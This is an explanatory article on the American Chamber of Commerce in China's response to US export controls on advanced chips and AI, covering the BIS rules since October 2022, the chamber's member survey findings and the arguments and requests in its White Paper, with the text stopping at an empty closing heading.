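# AmCham China and the US export controls on advanced chips and AI

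## The chamber and the US controls it responded to

The American Chamber of Commerce in China (AmCham China) is a non-profit association of companies, most of them American, that do business in China. Some of its members sell advanced chips, the high-performance processors that train and run artificial intelligence. Since 7 October 2022 the US government has used export controls to restrict sales to China of those chips and the tools for making them. Export controls are rules that forbid sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad, or require a government licence to do so. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these controls. AmCham China has responded with member surveys, policy recommendations and visits to officials in Washington and Beijing.

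### An American chamber with a Chinese licence

Eight American companies, including Standard Oil, founded the chamber in Beijing in 1919. It disbanded around 1937, at the start of the war with Japan, and re-formed in 1981 with a few dozen members, no staff and no office. It also had no legal standing, and according to its own history, Chinese officials were often reluctant to meet an unregistered body. AmCham China's *AmCham Timeline* dates official recognition to April 1991. The chamber still works under that arrangement and describes itself as licensed by China's government to represent American business on the mainland. It lobbies both the US and Chinese governments and needs the goodwill of both, and China's government can withdraw its licence.

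Before it opened a Chengdu chapter in October 2023, the chamber put its membership at nearly 1,000 companies. More recently, AmCham China (2026) advertised more than 800 corporate members. Foreign companies from outside the United States can also join. Members elect the board, which in 2026 includes executives of Apple, Microsoft, IBM, Boeing and Nvidia. Nvidia designs the leading AI chips, so at least one company represented on the board has a great deal of money at stake in the chip rules.

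AmCham China is easy to confuse with two other American business groups. AmCham Shanghai, founded in 1915, is a separate organisation with 3,000 members from 1,500 companies. The US-China Business Council, based in Washington, has about 270 American member companies, according to *Member Survey 2026* (Sullivan, 2026). AmCham China ran joint surveys on tariffs with AmCham Shanghai in 2019, and its president, Michael Hart, has joined the Shanghai chamber's delegation to Washington. But each group surveys its own members, so their survey percentages are not interchangeable.

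AmCham China's positions start with a survey of senior executives at member companies. Every autumn the chamber asks them about profits, investment plans and relations between the two governments, and early the next year it publishes the answers as the China Business Climate Survey. Each survey is named after the year of publication, so the answers date from the year before. Members answered the questions for AmCham China's *China Business Climate Survey Report* (2023) between mid-October and mid-November 2022, in the first weeks after the October rules. For AmCham China's *2026 China Business Climate Survey Report* (2026), the chamber collected 368 valid responses between 22 October and 20 November 2025.

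The chamber publishes its recommendations in a second publication, the *American Business in China White Paper*, which it has produced since the late 1990s. Volunteers from member companies draft it in committees and working groups, with one chapter per industry or policy field. The chamber's policy staff then edit the drafts to express shared concerns rather than one company's position. More than 200 company representatives worked on the 2026 edition, which AmCham China (2026) released in April with over 100 recommendations in 37 chapters. The drafters stay anonymous so that companies can speak more freely about two governments that regulate them, but outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a chipmaker, a customer or a law firm wanted a given sentence.

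Delegations then take the book to officials. In July 2025 Hart presented it to a vice minister at China's Ministry of Commerce, and in June 2026 he and the chairman, James Zimmerman, took the new edition to senior Chinese officials. Each May, about 20 delegates also spend a week in Washington on the "DC Doorknock". AmCham China (2025) reports that delegates on the 2025 trip split up to visit nine congressional offices and later met officials from the State, Commerce and Treasury departments and the National Security Council. The chamber prefers to call this "informed dialogue" rather than formal advocacy. Across 2025 the chamber, which is based in Beijing, counted more than 100 meetings with Chinese government representatives and more than 20 with the US government.

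The chamber has had a volunteer Export Compliance Working Group since 2006, long before the chip rules. Its purpose is to follow licensing decisions and help companies on both sides understand and obey the rules. AmCham China's *2023 American Business in China White Paper* (2023) has a chapter on the subject, "High-Tech Trade and Export Controls", which describes the then-recent export restrictions as the broadest ever placed on China's chip industry.

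### The rules of 7 October 2022

The stated aim of the controls was military. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the release announcing the rules, BIS argued that China used advanced chips and supercomputers to produce weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to make its military planning faster and more accurate, and to commit human rights abuses.

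The 2022 rules covered all of China, including civilian buyers, because restricting only military buyers had proved difficult. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an earlier control that failed. In 2015 the US government stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to China's National University of Defense Technology, but the university kept getting them through shell companies and used them to build world-leading supercomputers. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which is meant to give the military access to the best commercial technology, made military and civilian buyers even harder to separate.

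The controls applied at four points, the most obvious being the chip itself. According to CSIS's summary, a seller needed a licence for any chip that could both perform at least 300 trillion operations per second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. This covered the chips that data centres link together to train large AI models, but not powerful games console chips, which work alone. Officials told sellers to expect a "presumption of denial", meaning that BIS would normally refuse the licence. Even an American company with a data centre in China could not count on getting one.

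A country that cannot buy chips may try to make them, so BIS also restricted chipmaking tools, the machines and software that manufacture chips. Here the thresholds depend on what a factory produces:

- logic chips, which do the computing, at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, with the newer three-dimensional kinds of transistor;
- DRAM, or short-term memory, at 18 nanometres half-pitch or less;
- NAND flash, or long-term storage, with 128 layers or more.

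A smaller number of nanometres means a more advanced chip. BIS applied the presumption of denial to suppliers of Chinese-owned factories at these levels, but decided case by case for suppliers of factories in China owned by foreign multinationals. It also required licences for parts that Chinese firms would need to build their own chipmaking tools.

Some of the thresholds were set at levels China's industry had already reached. SMIC, its most advanced maker of logic chips, already had a 14-nanometre production line. CSIS saw this as a deliberate attempt to push Chinese chipmaking back below its existing level, which goes further than BIS's own description of the aim. AmCham China's members described part of what the limits covered as mature technology, meaning older generations of chips and tools that China can already make or buy elsewhere. Much of the later disagreement is about which description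 fits.

The third point was production outside the United States. Rules on American exports alone would have left Chinese companies free to order their chips from a factory in Taiwan. BIS closed that route with the foreign direct product rule, which extends US licensing to goods made abroad with American technology. Every advanced chip factory depends on American tools, so the rule reaches nearly all of them. It applied more broadly to 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled exports. These licences are often refused.

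The last restriction barred "US persons", a legal term that covers American citizens, residents and companies, from supporting the development or production of chips at certain factories in China without a licence. The restriction matters because chipmakers rely on their toolmakers' engineers to advise, troubleshoot and repair on site, and without them a production line may slow or stop.

The tool restrictions took effect on 7 October, the limits on US persons on 12 October and the chip controls on 21 October. BIS briefed allies beforehand, but the United States imposed the controls unilaterally. Multilateral controls are applied by several supplier countries together. The difference matters because a buyer may be able to get an equivalent item from another country or at home, which trade lawyers call foreign availability. Japan and the Netherlands, where the main rival toolmakers are based,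 did not introduce their own restrictions until 2023.

On the same October day, BIS tightened its procedure for end-use visits, which the chamber's members knew well. In these visits, arranged with the Chinese government, American officials check how a buyer uses an exported item. If they cannot check a company, they can put it on the Unverified List. Under the new policy, a company would go on that list if Beijing had not allowed a visit within 60 days of the request, and after another 60 days BIS could begin moving it to the much harsher Entity List. BIS added 31 companies to the Unverified List that day and removed nine. China had suspended talks on export controls in the second half of 2022, but according to the working group, it began to arrange visits again after presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Bali that November.

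### What changed after 2022

Nvidia soon began selling China the A800 and H800, which stayed under the chip threshold by exchanging data more slowly than its best processors, while keeping most of their computing power. In October 2023 BIS replaced the data-exchange test with measures of computing power and its density, which brought both chips under the controls. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* lists the changes to the tool rules: more types of equipment, licence requirements for 21 further countries under a US arms embargo, and a more precise rule on US persons. From November 2023, sending advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China also required a licence, wherever the chips were going. That requirement still applies, and BIS confirmed it in guidance of 31 May 2026, according to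 Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

In December 2024 BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List. It also extended the controls to more kinds of chipmaking tools and, for the first time, to the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside AI processors. The "AI Diffusion Rule" of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. It would also have extended controls to the weights of closed AI models, the learned numbers that make a model work, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but days before the deadline the new Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

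Policy on AI chips made for China then changed direction within months. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China. In July the government promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to hand over 15 percent of the revenue. On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip that Nvidia had not weakened for the Chinese market. A BIS rule of 15 January 2026 put this into effect by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips of that class. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes the conditions: enough supply for American customers, independent testing in the United States, and safeguards against unauthorised remote use. *US Commerce Department Revises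 License Review Policy* (2026) notes that chips entering the country for testing would presumably face a 25 percent tariff.

The Affiliates Rule of 29 September 2025 had meanwhile alarmed companies well outside the chip trade. It extended the restrictions on listed organisations to any company in which they held half the shares or more, so exporters had to trace ownership through several layers of firms in countries that disclose little about it. The US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comment on Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates* cites an estimate of more than 20,000 Chinese entities directly affected, and reports that American suppliers were pausing even harmless shipments to avoid accidental violations.

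The council also blamed the rule for severe Chinese retaliation. Beijing could retaliate strongly by restricting exports of rare earths, because China refines most of the world's supply. These metals are used in powerful magnets for motors, weapons and industrial machinery. China had required export licences for seven of them since April 2025, in response to new American tariffs. On 9 October, ten days after the Affiliates Rule, it announced much wider controls, which would have covered five more of the metals and some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese material.

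After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November, and China suspended its October controls for about as long. The April licence requirement for rare earths stayed in place. According to the South China Morning Post (2026), the chamber's 2026 White Paper counts rare-earth controls and licensing delays among the barriers to business. Both suspensions were due to expire around 10 November 2026. After Trump's state visit to China in May 2026, Mayer Brown expected the two sides to extend the truce (*Trump's China Visit Will Likely Extend Trade Truce*, 2026). The Busan meeting also matters for the survey evidence because the chamber had begun collecting answers for its 2026 edition eight days earlier.

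The newest rule covers chips that never enter China. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and train its models there over the internet. Since 19 November 2026, advanced chips have needed a licence if they are for a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get round the limits on physical shipments. AmCham China had published its 2026 survey and White Paper months earlier.

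## What the member surveys found, and what they can show

The Business Climate Survey and most of its questions are much older than the chip rules. One question is whether "US-China trade tensions" have changed members' plans, which covers tariffs, sanctions and Chinese retaliation as well as export controls. The 2026 edition includes a more specific question about how export controls affect members, but it does not separate American controls from Chinese ones. The surveys are therefore fairly good evidence of the mood among American companies in China, but much weaker evidence about the chip rules.

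### The autumn of 2022

Just after the first chip rules, 319 companies answered the survey for AmCham China's *2023 China Business Climate Survey Report* (2023). Of these, 29 percent said trade tensions had led them to delay or cancel investment in China, up from 18 percent a year earlier. The share reporting no effect on their strategy fell from 42 to 27 percent. For the year ahead, 46 percent expected US-China relations to get worse, almost twice the previous year's share.

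The chip rules are one of several things that may have contributed to this jump. The chamber leaned toward them as an explanation, writing that tensions weighed most on technology companies because the two countries were facing off over semiconductors. But in November 2022 China was also still enforcing its zero-Covid policy. Members ranked Covid measures second among their business challenges, at 55 percent, behind US-China tensions at 66 percent, and two-thirds said that lockdowns explained much of their financial trouble that year. The tariffs from the earlier trade war also remained in force, and 43 percent of members wanted future talks to lower them. Companies that planned to invest less cited relations with Washington, but also uncertainty about China's own policies and slower Chinese growth.

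If the chip rules were the main reason members held back investment, companies that sell chips should have held back more than companies that run hotels. Outsiders cannot make that comparison because the chamber published answers to the investment question only for all members combined.

The survey did break down the causes of falling profit margins by sector. Among technology companies whose margins fell, 24 percent gave worsening US-China relations as the main cause, more than the share that blamed Covid. In the consumer sector, 65 percent of companies with falling margins blamed Covid. But the technology figure represents only about four companies, because 65 technology companies answered the survey and 27 percent of them, or about 17, reported lower margins.

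### Three more autumns

The chamber has asked the same main questions every year. The table shows the results for four of them in the surveys since the export controls were introduced. The number of responses for the 2024 edition comes from BOFIT (2024), a research institute of the Bank of Finland. The other figures for that edition come from the comparison columns in AmCham China's *2025 China Business Climate Survey Report* (2025).

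| Survey | Answered | Responses | US-China tensions among top five challenges | Expected relations to worsen | Delayed or cancelled investment | Had begun moving production or sourcing out of China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Oct–Nov 2022 | 319 | 66% | 46% | 29% | 12% |
| 2024 | Oct–Nov 2023 | 343 | 61% | 24% | 21% | 11% |
| 2025 | Oct–Nov 2024 | 368 | 63% | 51% | 22% | 17% |
| 2026 | Oct–Nov 2025 | 368 | 58% | 21% | 15% | 18% |

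BIS tightened the chip controls in October 2023 and again in December 2024. If the controls had been the main influence on investment, the share of companies delaying or cancelling it should have stayed high or risen. Instead it fell by eight points after the first year, barely moved in the second and fell again in the third. (The text of the 2026 report attributes the comparison figure of 22 percent to a survey in May 2025. The legend of its chart says 2024, which must be right, because the 2025 edition had already published the same figure.)

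Expectations about relations swing much more widely, moving with political and diplomatic events. They improved in autumn 2023, around a meeting between Biden and Xi, but fell sharply a year later, when the US presidential election took place midway through the survey period. They recovered with the Busan meeting in 2025, though the controls stayed in place in all three years.

Relocation has changed more slowly and steadily. By autumn 2025, 18 percent of respondents had begun to move production or sourcing out of China, up from 12 percent three years earlier. The leading reasons in the 2025 survey were trade tensions (44 percent) and geopolitical tensions (42 percent), while 25 percent cited US tariffs. Those members may well have included export controls in "trade tensions", but the answers do not separate them.

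The 2024 survey gives a stronger hint about technology companies. Sun reports in *AmCham China survey flags tensions and regulatory climate* that nearly a third of members said uncertainty in US-China economic relations was the main reason they had reduced their investment plans, and that the technology and R&D sector was hit particularly hard. But "uncertainty" could cover many things, from a new tariff to a visa problem.

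AmCham China has also long asked members what keeps them from innovating more in China. The most common answer is fear of technological decoupling, a split between the US and Chinese technology industries. In the 2025 survey, 29 percent chose it, up from 26 percent, and it was still the leading obstacle in 2026. Of the older questions, this one is probably the most closely related to the chip rules, because a company that cannot count on importing advanced chips has good reason to do its research elsewhere. But Chinese rules also contribute to decoupling. In the 2025 survey, 82 percent of technology and R&D companies said that China's requirements to store data locally hurt their competitiveness or operations there.

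Members also choose up to three goals for future trade talks. The share that wanted both governments to narrow their export controls rose from 14 percent in the 2024 survey to 21 percent in 2025. Several other goals drew the same share or slightly more in 2025, but 48 percent of members wanted China to open its market further.

### The flash survey of May 2025

In spring 2025 the two governments raised tariffs on each other's goods, and the chamber ran a short extra survey instead of waiting for autumn. The survey received answers from 112 companies between 23 and 28 May (AmCham China, 2025). Tariffs were the main issue, and a majority of respondents reported significantly higher costs and lower revenue. The chamber later reported that 74 percent of the May respondents were feeling the effect of some tariff, compared with 60 percent that autumn. Technology companies had some relief, as 54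 percent of them had received tariff exemptions from China.

When members described pressure from the US government, they mainly cited export controls and incentives to bring production home, though no company reported moving production back to the United States. China's new controls on rare earths affected few respondents, but 75 percent of those affected expected to run out of stock within three months.

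That 75 percent is easy to misuse. Under the heading "Caution on Data Interpretation", the chamber wrote that rare earths affected only "a niche group of respondents" and that too much emphasis on them could misrepresent wider business opinion. AmCham China (2025) notes on its website that only members receive the full results, so outsiders cannot find out how many companies the 75 percent represents. The most quotable figures in the 2026 survey raise the same problem, but readers can calculate the number of companies from the published data.

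### Export controls in the 2026 survey

Technology and R&D companies made up 86 of the 368 respondents to the 2026 edition of the survey. AmCham China asked whether trade tensions had increased various non-tariff barriers over the past year, and 49 percent of respondents had seen no increase. Export controls, cited by 14 percent, were among the three most common complaints, along with slower customs clearance and slower approval of licences.

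Companies affected by export controls said the restricted products were mainly either rare earths or high-end semiconductors and electronics. At least 40 percent of these companies named each group, and some named both, since the two shares add up to more than 100 percent. About 60 percent had applied for a licence or an exemption, mostly companies in technology and R&D or in resources and industry, and long waits were one of the main obstacles. According to the chamber, more than half said the controls had significantly affected their operations and investment decisions.

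The chamber also asked what the controls had changed. Of the affected companies, 65 percent reported higher compliance and operating costs, and 27 percent expected higher production costs. Thirty-eight percent were shifting their supply chains or planning to, and 15 percent planned to do more of their business inside China.

How many companies is that? The chamber does not print the base, meaning the number of respondents of which each percentage is a share, but a reader can reconstruct it:

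1. Fourteen percent of 368 is 51.5. Since the chamber rounds to whole percentages, the real number of affected companies lies between 50 and 53.
2. Only 52 fits the published answers. No whole number of companies out of 50 or 53 rounds to 65 percent, and none out of 51 rounds to the 21 percent who reported some "other" effect.
3. Sixty-five percent of 52 is 34 companies.
4. Thirty-four out of 368 is 9 percent.

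This assumes that the companies that had reported export controls as a barrier, and only those, answered the later questions. The good fit in the second step suggests that they did. The same arithmetic gives the other effects:

| Reported effect | Share of affected companies | Number of companies | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher compliance and operating costs | 65% | 34 | 9% |
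| Shifting supply chains, or planning to | 38% | 20 | 5% |
| Expecting higher production costs | 27% | 14 | 4% |
| Planning to localise further in China | 15% | 8 | 2% |

The chamber's wording makes it easier to misread the 65 percent figure. The sentence beside the chart reads "Among responding companies, 65% are facing rising compliance costs", which sounds like 65 percent of all 368 respondents, or about 240 companies. But the heading above it makes clear that the chart covers only affected companies.

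The 9 percent figure does not measure the effect of the chip rules either. It is too high in one respect, because some of the 34 companies were dealing with China's controls on rare earths and perhaps not with American rules at all. The question about higher costs does not separate the Chinese controls from the American ones.

In other respects, nine percent may be too low. The chamber asked about an increase in barriers over the past year, so a chip company that had needed licences since 2022 could truthfully answer that nothing had changed. The survey also gives a chip designer that loses billions of dollars in sales the same weight as a small law firm that has never exported anything. Half of the respondents, 186 of them, were consumer or services companies, few of which are likely to sell restricted products. The technology and industrial sectors together had 157 respondents. If all 52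 affected companies were in those two sectors, they made up a third of the respondents there, compared with 14 percent of all respondents.

After the tariff escalation of 2025, the most common goal for trade talks was lower tariffs, chosen by 59 percent of all respondents, followed by better access to the Chinese market (50 percent) and stronger protection of intellectual property (26 percent). Narrower export controls were chosen by 19 percent, slightly fewer than the year before. Nineteen percent of the 368 respondents is about 70 companies, more than the 52 that reported export controls as a growing barrier. Some members evidently want looser controls without having felt any recent tightening. They may have been under the controls for years, or fear further restrictions. Some of the 70 may have had only China's controls in mind, because the option refers to the "respective" controls of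 both countries.

### Who answers and who is missing

Participation is voluntary. AmCham China says about half of its member companies supplied data for the 2024 edition. The 368 responses to the 2026 edition represent at most 46 percent of its more than 800 members. The chamber does not show how the members who responded differ from those who did not. The results could exaggerate the harm if companies with a complaint are more willing to fill in a long questionnaire, or understate it if companies in the middle of delicate licence applications prefer to say nothing.

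The chamber surveys only companies that are still in China and still pay their membership fees, which almost certainly makes the harm look smaller. A supplier that lost its Chinese customers to the controls and closed its office there is no longer in the sample. If enough such companies leave, the average answer can improve from one year to the next even though no remaining company is doing better. This may partly explain the falling share of delayed investment, but nobody can tell how much without data on departures.

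The respondents and the options they can choose also change from year to year. US-China tensions had been the top business challenge for five years in a row until the 2026 survey, when 64 percent chose China's slowing economy and 58 percent chose the tensions. But the chamber had not offered the slowing economy as an option in earlier surveys.

The "technology and R&D" sector combines computer hardware and telecommunications with aircraft, medicines and medical devices, and there is no separate category for semiconductors. Its 86 companies in the 2026 survey may include only a handful that make or sell advanced chips.

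Small groups also bring random error. Even if the 52 affected companies were a random sample of a much larger group, the 65 percent figure would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. They are not, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Members also know that officials in Beijing and Washington read the results. In the 2023 edition, the chamber's chairman thanked policymakers for their close attention, and the 2025 edition describes the survey as "a tool for shaping the future". Members therefore have a reason to stress the policies they want changed. Their answers may still be accurate, but they are all executives' own assessments, and the published reports do not check them against sales, licence or employment records.

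### A second survey, with different companies

The US-China Business Council (USCBC) addresses what the controls cost American exporters more directly than AmCham China does, because it asks members about sales lost to competitors. USCBC (2024) surveyed members in June and July 2024, including company representatives in the United States as well as in China. Most spoke for large multinationals with decades of experience in China, and about 40 percent represented companies with $1 billion in Chinese revenue the year before. Headquarters staff may know of a licence refusal or lost contract that the China office never heard about, and small service firms carry less weight than in AmCham China's sample.

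USCBC's *Member Survey 2024* (2024) reports that growing American export controls, sanctions and investment screening were damaging companies' relationships with Chinese customers and in some cases ending them. AmCham China's 2026 questions about costs and supply chains might not capture these losses, because a company that has lost a customer may have lower compliance costs than before.

The two surveys were also conducted at different times, which explains some of their apparent disagreement about which policy hurts most. Tariffs ranked only eighth among the challenges that the council's members listed in summer 2024, but they topped the wish list of AmCham China's members in autumn 2025, after a year of tariff increases.

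The council's survey shares several weaknesses with the chamber's. The council's members are also self-selected and have an interest in looser rules, and the survey's finding on customer relationships combines three policies, only one of which is export controls. An American supplier usually knows when it has lost an order, but it may not know whether the Chinese customer found an equivalent product elsewhere or had to settle for a worse one.

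## What the chamber argued and asked for

AmCham China's fullest public case against the chip controls is the export-control chapter of its *2023 White Paper* (2023). More than 15 members of the Export Compliance Working Group worked on the analysis, according to a sentence that appears only in the Chinese text. The group included both sellers and buyers. The chamber's *Export Compliance Working Group (ECWG)* (2023) lists 14 active members, including the American chip companies AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, the Dutch toolmaker ASML, and SMIC, the Chinese chipmaker whose existing production the new thresholds threatened.

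The chamber did not ask Washington to abandon the controls. It wrote that it understood the government's concerns about national security and intellectual property, and that its members would comply. Its objection was that many of the controls would fail. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Exports, including exports to China, make American companies more competitive. They allow larger production runs, pay for research and keep companies familiar with foreign technology.
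2. If a Chinese buyer can get an equivalent product from another country or at home, a unilateral American control costs an American company the sale and does nothing for security.
3. Many of the controlled products are available in one of these ways, and some are mature technology that China can already produce.
4. Washington should therefore review the controls and remove those that do not achieve its aims.

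The conclusion follows only for products that Chinese buyers can replace. Under the test in US export regulations, foreign availability exists if buyers can get a non-American product of comparable quality in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective. The chamber did not apply such a test in the chapter or name any product or rival supplier. Foreign availability is quite different for tools and for chips.

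### Chipmaking tools and the allied controls

The chamber's argument was strongest on chipmaking tools, at least at first, because Dutch and Japanese rivals did not yet face similar limits. CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* records that the Netherlands and Japan announced their own controls in March 2023. According to the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review (2023), Japan's took effect on 23 July and covered 23 types of equipment, and the Dutch ones followed on 1 September. So for nine to eleven months, Dutch and Japanese companies could keep selling some tools that their American competitors could not.

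Hull (2023), a former acting head of BIS, shared this worry. In testimony to a congressional commission in April 2023, he argued that controls must take foreign availability into account and that the United States could no longer keep a wide variety of products from its adversaries by acting alone. But he still wanted controls, which he described as a temporary solution that may become less effective every day. That makes them a way to gain time.

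Once Japan and the Netherlands joined the controls, the argument about diverted sales became much weaker for the tools they covered. Some tools remained outside the Japanese and Dutch lists, but American licensing may have been a bigger gap. Fuller (2023), in *Tech War or Phony War*, found that the US government had been surprisingly generous with licences for chipmaking tools since October 2022, and that this had reduced the harm to China's advanced chipmakers. China had made little progress in replacing the critical American, Dutch and Japanese machines.

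Fuller's account is awkward for the chamber. Both thought the controls were achieving less than Washington hoped, but they pointed to different causes. If Chinese factories can easily buy or build equivalent tools, as the chamber argued, the United States may as well sell its own. If the factories are getting by on American machines that BIS licensed, as Fuller argued, stricter licensing would hurt them. Fuller's evidence favours the second explanation for the most advanced tools in 2023, but it is less informative about simpler machines or what Chinese toolmakers have achieved since.

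The chamber reached its verdict in the controls' first months, before allied controls were in force, whereas CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* describes a policy that officials planned over five years or longer. Rhodium Group's *All In*, an analysis of the October 2023 rules, called American policy a bet that reluctant allies would eventually cooperate and that American innovation would stay ahead of Chinese efforts to replace it. By then the allies were partly cooperating, but it takes longer to tell whether American innovation will stay ahead.

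### Advanced chips and Chinese AI

The "available from another country" argument was weak from the start for the chips that train large AI models, because the foreign direct product rule covers nearly every factory that can make them. The remaining possibility was that China could make its own.

In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC. The phone alarmed many people in Washington, but CSIS's *China’s Semiconductor Industry Advances despite U.S. Export Controls* treats it as the unsurprising result of Chinese companies adjusting skilfully to the controls. The phone was good evidence that SMIC could make better chips than the rules were supposed to allow, but much weaker evidence that China could replace Nvidia, because a phone needs one small processor and a large AI model needs thousands of big ones working together.

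Evidence from 2025 suggests a real shortage of AI chips in China. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. Kessler was defending the controls, so his estimate deserves some caution. The Chinese lab DeepSeek had no such motive when it wrote, in its December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model, that it had trained the model with less computing power than the leading closed models and that V3.2 knew less about the world as a result. Export controls are a likely reason DeepSeek used less computing power, though a smaller budget would have the same effect.

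The evidence from 2026 is more indirect. It comes from companies renting computing power abroad, which BIS restricted in November. A company with plenty of equivalent chips at home would have less reason to rent, although companies could also rent for price or convenience.

Even under the controls, a Chinese lab that is short of chips can still build strong models by using its chips more efficiently, and Chinese companies have a reason to look for ways round the controls. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Bilateral and China's External Economic and Trade Relations* (2023) reports that the 2022 rules limited China's access to key parts of the chip industry, and that China responded by recruiting more foreign talent and working harder to circumvent the rules. Still, the chamber's claim that unilateral controls would "serve only to inhibit US companies' trade"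 was probably wrong for advanced chips.

When Washington relaxed its controls in January 2026, it did not follow the chamber's reasoning either. A test based on foreign availability would first free the products that China can easily get elsewhere, but BIS opened case-by-case review to the powerful H200. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) reports that a chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, which excludes special designs for export. The change also makes later evidence harder to interpret, since a Chinese lab's results in late 2026 may partly depend on chips that it could not have bought a year earlier.

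### What counts as mature technology

The chamber's members believed that many of the restrictions covered technologies that were "already mature" and essential to consumer goods. The chapter does not define "mature", which in the industry usually means chips of 28 nanometres and above. The limit for logic chips, at 16 or 14 nanometres, was well below that. Winston & Strawn's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Industries* concluded that BIS had calibrated the rule to leave the mature industry alone. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* likewise lists continued sales of less advanced technology, to limit the damage to American companies, as one of the policy's three aims.

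The chamber had a better case if "mature" means whatever China can already make, because SMIC had a 14-nanometre line before the rules. But SMIC built its production on imported tools, and a factory needs spare parts, repairs and new machines to keep running and to expand. China's ability to make 14-nanometre chips in 2022 did not mean it could keep making them in volume on its own. The chamber concluded from that ability that controls on such chips could only harm supply chains. It did not try to show that Chinese factories could manage without their foreign suppliers, which it needed to do to support that conclusion.

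The idea returned in 2025 in the chamber's magazine, where Larkin suggested in *Escalate or Stabilize* that the United States review its controls on chip technology and adjust their levels to match China's current capabilities. Larkin, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, now runs a trade consultancy. The magazine's articles do not necessarily represent the chamber's views. The proposal is attractive because a control on something China makes in large quantities achieves little. But each Chinese advance could lead the United States to relax its controls again, and if it relaxed controls on tools, that could help Chinese factories make the next advance.

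### Lost sales and research budgets

The argument about research money, which does not depend on foreign availability, is that chip companies spend heavily on research and have less to spend when they lose a large market. The US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comment on December 5 and January 16 Export Control Rules* reports that council members had lost revenue, laid off staff and cut research. It also cites the council's member survey, in which 91 percent of respondents called China important for their global competitiveness and about 23 percent of all respondents said they would not be globally competitive without it. These percentages cover everything the companies do in China, not just advanced chips.

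The effect on an AI chip seller also depends on whether it can find another customer. The requirement that H200 sales leave enough supply for American buyers makes sense only if Chinese and American buyers might compete for the same chips. In such a market, a chip that Nvidia cannot sell in China may well go to an American buyer instead, and its research budget shrinks little. A toolmaker has a harder time replacing a lost customer because few companies build advanced chip factories.

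The chamber supported its case with one figure, that "many publicly traded companies" were projecting losses in the billions of dollars. It did not name the companies, give a total or specify the period. It also did not say whether "losses" meant lower profits or only lower sales, which would be a much smaller blow. Even a precise figure would not show whether the controls work, because American suppliers would lose their Chinese customers whether the controls worked perfectly or those customers switched to a Japanese supplier. The losses are still a reason to ask whether the controls are worth their cost.

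### Requests to Washington and Beijing

The chamber asked the US government to:

- impose controls together with other governments, reconsider any that remained unilateral and remove those that did not meet American policy goals;
- consider what was available in China and from other suppliers before it wrote new controls;
- talk to Chinese companies before adding them to the Entity List, and give listed companies clearer guidance on how to get off it;
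- keep publishing answers to common questions and explain the rules to companies operating in China.

The first request would not have suited every company in the working group. Veeco, an American toolmaker on the list of active members, had reason to want its foreign competitors under the same limits. If the Netherlands adopted those limits, ASML would lose Chinese sales and SMIC would lose suppliers. The agreed text could lead either to fewer American controls or to more allied ones, and for tools the allied controls came first.

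The chamber complained that BIS often listed companies without contacting them first and with only a general explanation, which made it almost impossible for them to answer the charge. Early talks with a company might clear up a mistake or persuade it to stop the activity that worried officials, but a company with advance warning can also stockpile whatever it is about to lose access to. The chamber did not discuss this risk. Clearer guidance for companies already on the list carries less of it.

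The chamber wanted Beijing to complete the outstanding end-use visits quickly, because delays were holding up licences for American exporters. China had often refused or postponed the visits, citing Covid restrictions or scheduling problems, according to the South China Morning Post. The chamber had credited the improvement to the meeting between Biden and Xi in Bali, but the newspaper's source said that the 60-day deadline, one of the October 2022 rules, made the affected companies much more anxious to find a solution. The meeting may have helped, but if the source was right, some of the progress that the chamber welcomed came from the deadline.

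The other request to Beijing concerned military-civil fusion. The International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide* explains that the policy can make it hard for American companies to tell which Chinese customers have links to the military. The chamber recalled that companies from both countries had once cooperated on the understanding that their work would stay civilian.

The English and Chinese texts differ on what Beijing should do about military-civil fusion. In English, the chamber suggested "clarifying and actually unwinding the concept of military-civil fusion", which would mean undoing a policy. In Chinese, it suggested clarifying and dispelling American *concerns* about military-civil fusion. The difference could be a translator's slip, but the chamber needs the goodwill of both governments, so it also has a motive to word the request differently for each.

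The chamber's boldest request was to both governments, for a forum where officials and companies would work out how Chinese firms could obtain more American goods subject to export controls and how companies from the two countries could develop technology together. The US government had just written rules intended to do nearly the opposite for advanced chips.

### The rules of October 2023

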